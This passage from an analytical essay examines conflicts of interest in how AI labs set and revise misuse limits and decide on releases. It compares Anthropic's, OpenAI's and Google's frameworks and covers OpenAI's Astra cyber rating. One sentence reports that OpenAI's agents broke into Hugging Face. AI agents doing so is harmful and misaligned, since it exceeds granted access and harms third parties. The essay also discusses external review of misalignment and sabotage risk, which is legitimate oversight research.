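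Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount the advice and tried to compensate, or because they felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned. In a follow-up with house prices, also reported in the dissertation, 261 people worked in fixed pairs over four rounds. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a reason to exaggerate suggested $236,000 on average, and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

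Other researchers have not always found this effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) report in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. In experiments by Koch and Schmidt, disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found a similar benefit when the audience could punish bad advice.

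Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these more favourable experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave advice outside it, so feedback exposed them as liars. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug can usually believe, or at least claim, that it was the right choice. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is reasonable and probably matters for AI. Readers of a safety report can seldom soon find out whether its judgement about misuse was correct, so disclosure is unlikely to protect them much.

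### Moral seduction

The pressure from a conflict of interest can also build gradually. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" when it leads professionals to slant their conclusions without realising it. They focus on auditors, whom the audited company hires, pays and can dismiss.

In their account, an auditor might first accept a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would cast doubt on the auditor's earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done. At each point, honesty would bring an immediate loss of income and goodwill, while exposure is uncertain and far away.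 Many people would rather risk a larger loss than accept a certain one.

Something similar could happen over a series of model releases. A team accepts a borderline score because the test is noisy. It then compares the next model with that one and sees only a slightly higher score. By the third release, admitting that the model has crossed the threshold would raise the question of whether the second model had crossed it too.

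Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also argue that making people justify their decisions can increase bias. People who answer to a manager whose wishes they know tend to look for reasons to agree. They think more self-critically when they answer to an expert whom they respect and whose opinion they can't predict. The expert also needs authority. Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 revealed overstated profits.

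If most bias is sincere, investigators will rarely find a memo that proves it. A reviewer who searched a lab's emails for an order to weaken a test could easily find nothing and wrongly clear the team. The reviewer would learn more by collecting all the borderline decisions and counting how many favoured launch.

Moral seduction is a plausible theory, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. The year-by-year story of how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts is a hypothesis. According to the theory, people also accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves, but in the 2010 study it made no significant difference whether auditors made their own valuation before or after seeing the company's figures. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians and financial planners were biased when they judged conflict-of-interest rules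 for their own professions. Product teams may be similarly biased when they decide whether a misuse limit needs rewriting.

### From volunteers to expert teams

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers with a few dollars at stake. AI developers know far more about their subject, and their decisions could affect their careers. Expertise alone probably doesn't protect them from bias, since more experienced auditors were no less biased in the 2010 study. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe self-serving judgements of fairness among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, although some negotiators may have been stating a bargaining position rather than what they believed.

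The prospect of punishment might make more difference. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman say that leaving it out is perhaps the most serious limitation of their experiments, because real auditors can be sued and can ruin their firm's reputation. They doubt that these threats eliminate the bias, because the pressure to please a client is immediate and any punishment is distant. An individual's interests may also differ from the firm's. For example, a product manager whose promotion depends on this year's launch may have left before anyone discovers a problem.

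Reputation also works only if people can find out who gave bad advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect, and report that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse. They add that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to help with misuse, because the people who choose between AI models are mostly not the ones misuse would harm.

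These findings are harder to apply to teams because the experiments mostly measured individual judgements. Colleagues can correct each other's mistakes, especially if some have no stake in the launch. But if everyone answers to the same manager, they may share the same bias and take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. We can't infer from an eight-point difference in how often auditors approved hypothetical accounts how far a product team would move a refusal threshold. A separate safety team would also have its own bias. In the company-valuation experiment, buyers' agents were at least as biased as sellers' agents, in the opposite direction. The average of the two sides' valuations was $13.7 million, close to the experts' $14 million, so someone who heard both could have made a good estimate. But that works only if the two biases are about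 equally strong, and in a company one team may have much more influence than the other.

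## Who decides in the labs' safety frameworks

An AI lab's safety framework determines who decides whether to launch a model after hearing from the people who want to launch it and the people who test it for danger.

Suppose a new model does much better than its predecessor on a test of whether it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Someone has to interpret the score, someone must decide whether to release the model, and someone may check that decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assign these jobs differently and disclose different amounts about who does them.

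### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December 2026. Under this policy, the company's own experts assess the test results and draft a Risk Report on what the models can do, what safeguards they have, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

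The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic can go ahead. Afterwards they send the report, the internal feedback and their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They can therefore decide an ordinary case before the board or the trust has seen the report.

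Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" releases, but the policy doesn't set out the same sequence of drafting, criticism and notification for those releases as it does for Risk Reports.

The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. In the pathogen example, Anthropic might concede that its model helps novices but argue that a rival's model helps them just as much. Extra scrutiny makes sense because an owner who overestimates what attackers could get elsewhere will set too loose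 a limit. However, someone has to judge how large a role the argument plays, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The board also includes company executives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, chief executive Dario Amodei is a director and president Daniela Amodei chairs the board. The Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

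### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is involved in at least four of the six tasks. The officer proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive, approves releases, decides how the policy applies in unclear cases, and receives reports that someone has broken it. The officer also makes sure that safety work has enough resources and reviews major contracts. The contract review could matter if a large customer wanted weaker filters than the policy allows.

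GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. Version 3.4 of the policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", so it does not show whether Kaplan still has the job or whether the officer still has another role.

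A chief science officer who is also the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge the risks of models his own research helped create. There are good reasons to combine the roles, since he understands the models, can tell when a test is too easy, and is likely to have researchers' attention if he tells them to stop. A more junior officer with no other duties might learn of a problem late and struggle to get a launch delayed. But the company will also judge a chief science officer on how good its models are, which is far easier to see than how carefully he looked for ways to misuse them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that if the rewards for producing good models are strong, his work on misuse will suffer.

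The policy has some protections against a biased officer. Staff can report violations to at least one executive who doesn't work for the officer. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, so several people would have to stay silent to hide a misrepresented test.

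These protections work best against clear violations. An officer who interprets four ambiguous results in the company's favour has broken no rule, and might sincerely believe each interpretation was right. The policy also leaves open who appoints the officer, who can dismiss him, and what happens if he and the chief executive disagree. If the chief executive can replace him, his power to block a release is weaker than it appears in the policy.

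### Rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic's conditions for external reviewers are stricter than those for its own decision-makers. The executives who approve the report can own large stakes in the company, but a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in it, and neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their reporting line. None of these people may live with, be related to or be in a relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies, though it still allows reviewers who depend on them heavily.

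Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve its choice. This partly addresses a problem that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues identified in auditing, where the audited company hires the auditor. The Trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly, although it can't appoint a tougher one itself.

A full external review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model that helped novices make pathogens but had not crossed the research threshold would not require one. The Trust can demand a review even when these conditions are not met, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in 2026 that the Trust had not yet done so.

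The external review also comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, but it doesn't yet require this.

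METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The parts it reviewed covered automated research and models acting against their developers' wishes, not misuse, but the reviews show how outside review works in practice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

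The terms of these reviews varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A later project gave METR much more access, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals. Readers could see METR's overall judgement but could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

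Anthropic announced broader arrangements for outside review in mid-October 2026, shortly before METR published these two assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it reported that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio's work is likely to relate more directly to misuse. The August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a less conventional check, a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the misalignment assessment.

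### OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in the Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe risks, and in the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In the pathogen example, staff would first compare the model's score with a level OpenAI had set in advance. A high score would suggest that the model had reached the second of three tiers for biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

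A test score alone doesn't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff also consider how reliable the tests were and what human experts managed to do with the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This helps guard against wishful thinking, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule it out.

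OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. It may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the final decision belongs to chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates. A separate advisory group makes it harder for a product team to present only the evidence it likes. But Altman can reject the group's advice, and he is also responsible for the company's revenue.

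The Safety and Security Committee ranks above him and belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's policy gives the Trust no such power over an individual release, except when the argument from marginal risk plays a major role. To stop any other launch, the Trust would have to persuade the board to act or replace the directors it elects.

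The committee has its own conflict of interest. The foundation owns 26% of the business, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

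More people can propose changes to the rules at OpenAI than at Anthropic. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, they include the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of two safety teams, the general counsel and the top executives. The legal department runs the process and decides with colleagues which updates are needed. It presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", wording that does not require the committee to approve them.

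### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes in detail how staff should assess a model but gives very little information about who those staff are. They run "early warning" tests and compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the level of ability it considers critical. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If it reaches the critical level, they also have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

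Google can then release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. The framework doesn't identify this body, its members or the executive they report to. It describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" within the company but doesn't list them. An earlier version, from February 2025, named some of the bodies involved, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Google may have good internal controls, but outsiders can't tell from version 3.1 whether the person who accepts the risk also runs the product.

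Google's ordinary assessment includes comparison with rivals' models. If another company's public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards, staff can count that as a reason to think releasing Google's model adds little risk. Nobody more senior has to approve the argument, as the board and the Trust might at Anthropic. Under the framework, assessors should also keep safeguards proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The people who judge whether a model is safe enough therefore also consider how much the safeguards might limit innovation.

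The same governance function can make exceptions, such as letting Google give a new model to a few trusted testers before staff have fully assessed its dangerous abilities. That is probably sensible for a small private trial, and the testers may well find problems that the company's own staff missed.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The frameworks that four other developers published in 2025 also left the decision to company leaders. At Microsoft, staff write a recommendation based on tests run before and after adding safeguards. The executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, then make the final decision. Those executives may have less to gain from a particular launch than a product head would.

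At Amazon, the people who run the tests report any crossed threshold to the senior vice president whose team built the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The senior vice president is therefore involved from the start, alongside others with different priorities. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before release. Meta's leaders can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's framework provides for "risk owners", each responsible for an area such as cybersecurity, but gives less detail about who approves a launch.

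### The six tasks compared

The table shows who does each job for severe risks at the three labs with the most detailed current frameworks. It combines setting and revising a limit, because each lab uses much the same process for both.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and revising limits | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Trust | Safety, security, legal and executive leaders can propose; legal department runs the process | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |
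| Measuring | Internal experts, with some outside testing | Internal staff, with outside experts if OpenAI asks them | Internal staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Deciding on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Granting exceptions | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Company leaders, with a public statement if they relax safeguards because of a rival | The same unnamed function |
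| Checking the whole | Board, Trust and, in some cases, outside reviewers | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Internal legal, compliance and safety reviews |

At all three companies, employees do most of the measuring and insiders make the ordinary release decisions. The main differences are in the last two rows of the table. Anthropic has the clearest rule for when a decision must go beyond the executives, and OpenAI's overseer has the most direct power to stop a launch.

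### Where usefulness and limits first meet

When Kaplan held both posts, one person directly below Anthropic's chief executive was responsible for both usefulness and limits. If the Responsible Scaling Officer now has no part in building models, the lowest-ranking person responsible for both may be Dario Amodei. At OpenAI, that person is Altman or his designate. *Frontier Governance Framework* does not rule out his designating an executive who runs products, which would place both responsibilities at a lower level. At Google, the answer depends on who belongs to the governance function. Google DeepMind develops the company's Gemini models and employs many of its safety researchers, so Google DeepMind's chief executive, or someone below him, is probably responsible for both.

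Having the chief executive, rather than a product head, weigh usefulness against misuse limits has some advantages. A chief executive has to think about lawsuits, regulators and the company's reputation, while a product head may think mainly about the next launch. Safety staff can also write more freely when their pay and promotion don't depend on the product head. But a chief executive knows less about the tests, and several managers may have summarised the results first. Anthropic's rule that internal feedback must go with the report makes it harder for a manager to leave out a tester's objection.

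Responsibility for a model's usefulness and responsibility for its misuse limits can't meet above the chief executive unless an outsider has real power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that executives must defer to the board about releasing a dangerous model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly gives that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy is voluntary and the board can change it.

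Overseers might also hesitate to use their powers. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. He returned within days, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. Even so, the episode shows how hard it can be for directors to act against a successful chief executive. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

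Companies' checks on themselves can be useful but limited. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported several lapses. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily, but it judged for itself that they all posed minimal risk. The current policy requires an outside review about once a year to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether the company's decisions were right.

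### Everyday refusals

None of the three frameworks assigns anyone to set the everyday thresholds for when a model refuses a request, although these thresholds affect far more users than the release decision does.

Anthropic promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This sets a minimum for stopping attacks, but whoever controls the filters can choose any cut-off that meets it. The policy's four capability thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cybersecurity. The rules for the security engineer's exploit request therefore come mainly from other sources, such as Anthropic's usage policy.

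OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cybersecurity, but these also leave the companies a lot of choice in how to restrict a model. A developer can reduce the risk from a capable model by making it refuse more requests, checking users' identities or monitoring what they do. Google treats a model's refusal rate as one piece of evidence about its safeguards but doesn't set a required rate. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the far less restrictive GPT-5.6-Cyber the same risk rating.

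The rules are looser still after a launch, when a product manager might ask for a less sensitive biology filter. Anthropic's policy lets the company depart from the safeguards in its last Risk Report if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, usually in the next report. The company should also try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Google has to send material changes to the safety case back to its governance function. OpenAI updates its risk report for models covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier conclusion.

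All three rules depend on someone recognising that a change is large enough to count. A filter team could make five adjustments, each too small to count, and end up with a much looser limit. The people who want to make an adjustment will usually be the first to judge whether it matters.

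## What happened to labs' capability thresholds as models approached them

A change to an everyday filter may never become public, but labs publish new versions of their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare each capability threshold with the one it replaced. Anthropic keeps a dated log of its revisions. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The table lists the main changes at both companies and the model release closest in date to each change.

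| Date | Before | After | Nearest release | Lab's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Dangerous-capability tests every three months | Tests every six months | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Avoids rushed tests |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Persuasion is not tracked, and OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without them | o3 and o4-mini, a day later | Usage rules suit persuasion better |
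| 14 May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | "Minor revision" |
| 24 February 2026, Anthropic | Implied promise to pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | No such promise | Claude Opus 4.6, the same month | Pausing alone would put less careful rivals ahead |
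| 24 February 2026, Anthropic | Research threshold: a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A model could double the pace of AI progress | Claude Opus 4.6, the same month | Part of the same rewrite |
| 26 May 2026, Anthropic | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Revised threshold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the next month | Tracks the threat better |

Anthropic also added limits in these years. In March 2025, for example, it created a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

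Anthropic made the October 2024 change after a small lapse, when it finished a round of tests three days late and used the extra time to improve them. It doubled the interval between rounds to six months, arguing that a tight deadline led to worse testing. That may be right, but a model can improve a great deal in six months.

### Spring 2025

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, and barred the release of any model that still rated "high" after safeguards. OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion. In April 2025 it dropped the category and said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its models for political campaigning.

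A good argument for dropping the persuasion category is that harm may come from thousands of users doing slightly dishonest things, which a test before release would predict badly. But dropping the category also meant that no later model could fail it. The new clause about rivals made OpenAI's limits depend partly on its least careful competitor, although the company attached the conditions described earlier.

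In May, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its package of stronger protections against model theft and misuse for weapons. The standard no longer required protection against a sophisticated employee who planned to steal the model on their own behalf. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

A late correction could be innocent, because engineers may not learn which parts of a standard are achievable until they try to comply. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's later rewrite of the policy, has stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections took.

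Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 at launch as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make biological and other weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The decision is hard to explain by commercial pressure, since the company could have used the ambiguous results as an excuse to avoid the extra filters.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

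Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before dropping it. The 2023 policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the promise and moved the most demanding security measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

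Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy had created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic was unusually direct in admitting that a lab's interests could distort its measurements. It dealt with the problem by reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold. It could instead have kept those consequences and had someone unaffected by them do the measuring, but it argued that few outside organisations were ready for such work.

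Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the rewrite for GovAI, disliked it at first and then became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they point out that breaking the old promise would have embarrassed the company far more than reporting that a model's risk is too high and releasing it anyway.

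The change to the research threshold looks worse. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both this duty and the threshold, which was the one Anthropic was closest to crossing. It kept only a higher threshold and turned a similar argument into an industry-wide recommendation.

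In its defence, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its determination, so readers got some of the analysis an affirmative case would have contained.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" in the remaining threshold means doubling the overall speed at which AI capabilities improve. Some readers had taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic says it had always meant the former. Doubling the overall speed is probably harder, because research also depends on computing power, which doesn't double when researchers work twice as fast.

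Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and stopped mentioning cyber operations, which earlier versions had kept under assessment without a formal threshold. GovAI found no explanation for this. In April, Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although no cybersecurity threshold required it to.

Anthropic's short summary of the May 2026 revision doesn't indicate whether the new threshold for novel weapons is easier or harder to reach. When Fable 5 came out the following month, its filters blocked almost all biology, so any loosening of the threshold did not immediately affect users.

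### OpenAI's reorganisation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed who measures its models against capability thresholds. Johannes Heidecke, who had led its safety systems teams since 2024, left in July. In a memo seen by Zeff, a reporter at WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under her.

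Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the much shorter time between releases made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He told WIRED that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This makes sense because a separate team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished has little time to change anything. But a faster schedule also makes any delay more disruptive, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports critics' concern that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a release.

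The memo put safety under the people who build models, not directly under those who sell them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was running the product teams and took over sales strategy in the same week. Researchers are not neutral either, because the company judges them partly on how capable their models are. Glaese's background in alignment may make her more willing to object than other research executives, but she is now responsible for both sides of the decision.

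OpenAI had broken up safety teams before. In May 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, a team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI called the change "streamlining" ahead of its planned share sale. CTech, an Israeli news site, quoted Brockman as saying that better technology required "more robust" safeguards and that the change would integrate safety more deeply with model development.

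OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, OpenAI said the only leadership change was that Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, had moved to work on self-improving AI.

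The two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different risks, and the Financial Times has not disputed that these people report to Jain. Whether someone sees all their results and can object to a launch matters more than whether they still form a "team". OpenAI says that person is Jain, whose manager is also responsible for research.

Experienced people were leaving OpenAI at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, former Mission Alignment leader Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams.

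### The Astra decision

Soon after the new structure took effect, OpenAI spent several days testing Astra, a model in development, and concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

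OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI had already paused some training because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the combined effect of the break-in and the Astra finding. As of 18 August, the largest planned training run was still on hold and many Astra projects were waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI admitted "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored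 models. Both events contributed to the delays, so it is hard to say how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

The delay was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

The evidence for Astra's Critical rating was strong but not entirely consistent. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company determined to avoid the Critical rating could have relied on that second result, but OpenAI didn't. The rating also had some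 commercial value, since customers and investors could take it as a sign that Astra was extraordinarily capable.

### Tighter refusals and an unnamed approver

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the improvement was probably not just memorisation.

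OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports how the model handled legitimate requests. Without special access, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working exploit to prove a flaw, compared with 5% for the older model, Sol. For approved users of Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's access programme, Astra completed 92%. A security engineer who needed to confirm a bug would therefore have got less help from Astra than from Sol until OpenAI approved her, and at launch only a limited set of organisations had that access. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI also added a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use requests.

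In biology, SecureBio measured both kinds of error with the models' safeguards on:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused benign requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that OpenAI made Astra safer in biology mostly by lowering the cut-off for refusals, which also increased false refusals, rather than by improving its detector. On the two-bell-curve model used earlier, detector quality, d, is practically the same for both models, at about 2.7 for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, while the cut-off falls from 2.3 to 1.7. OpenAI's own biology test shows a smaller increase in false refusals, from 1.1% to 2.2%. Across all subjects, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors.

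The system card is vague about who accepted the remaining risk. An internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The passage names no one, so it isn't clear whether Altman made the decision himself or delegated it, or whether whoever made it also ran products. The passage also doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, which had the power to halt the release.

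The Astra episode is still evidence against the simple prediction that merging safety with research will loosen limits. Within weeks of the merger, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, delayed it and accepted more refusals in two sensitive fields. But its agents had just broken into another company, and regulators and the press were watching, so the same team might act differently without that pressure.

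### METR's review and Anthropic's declaration

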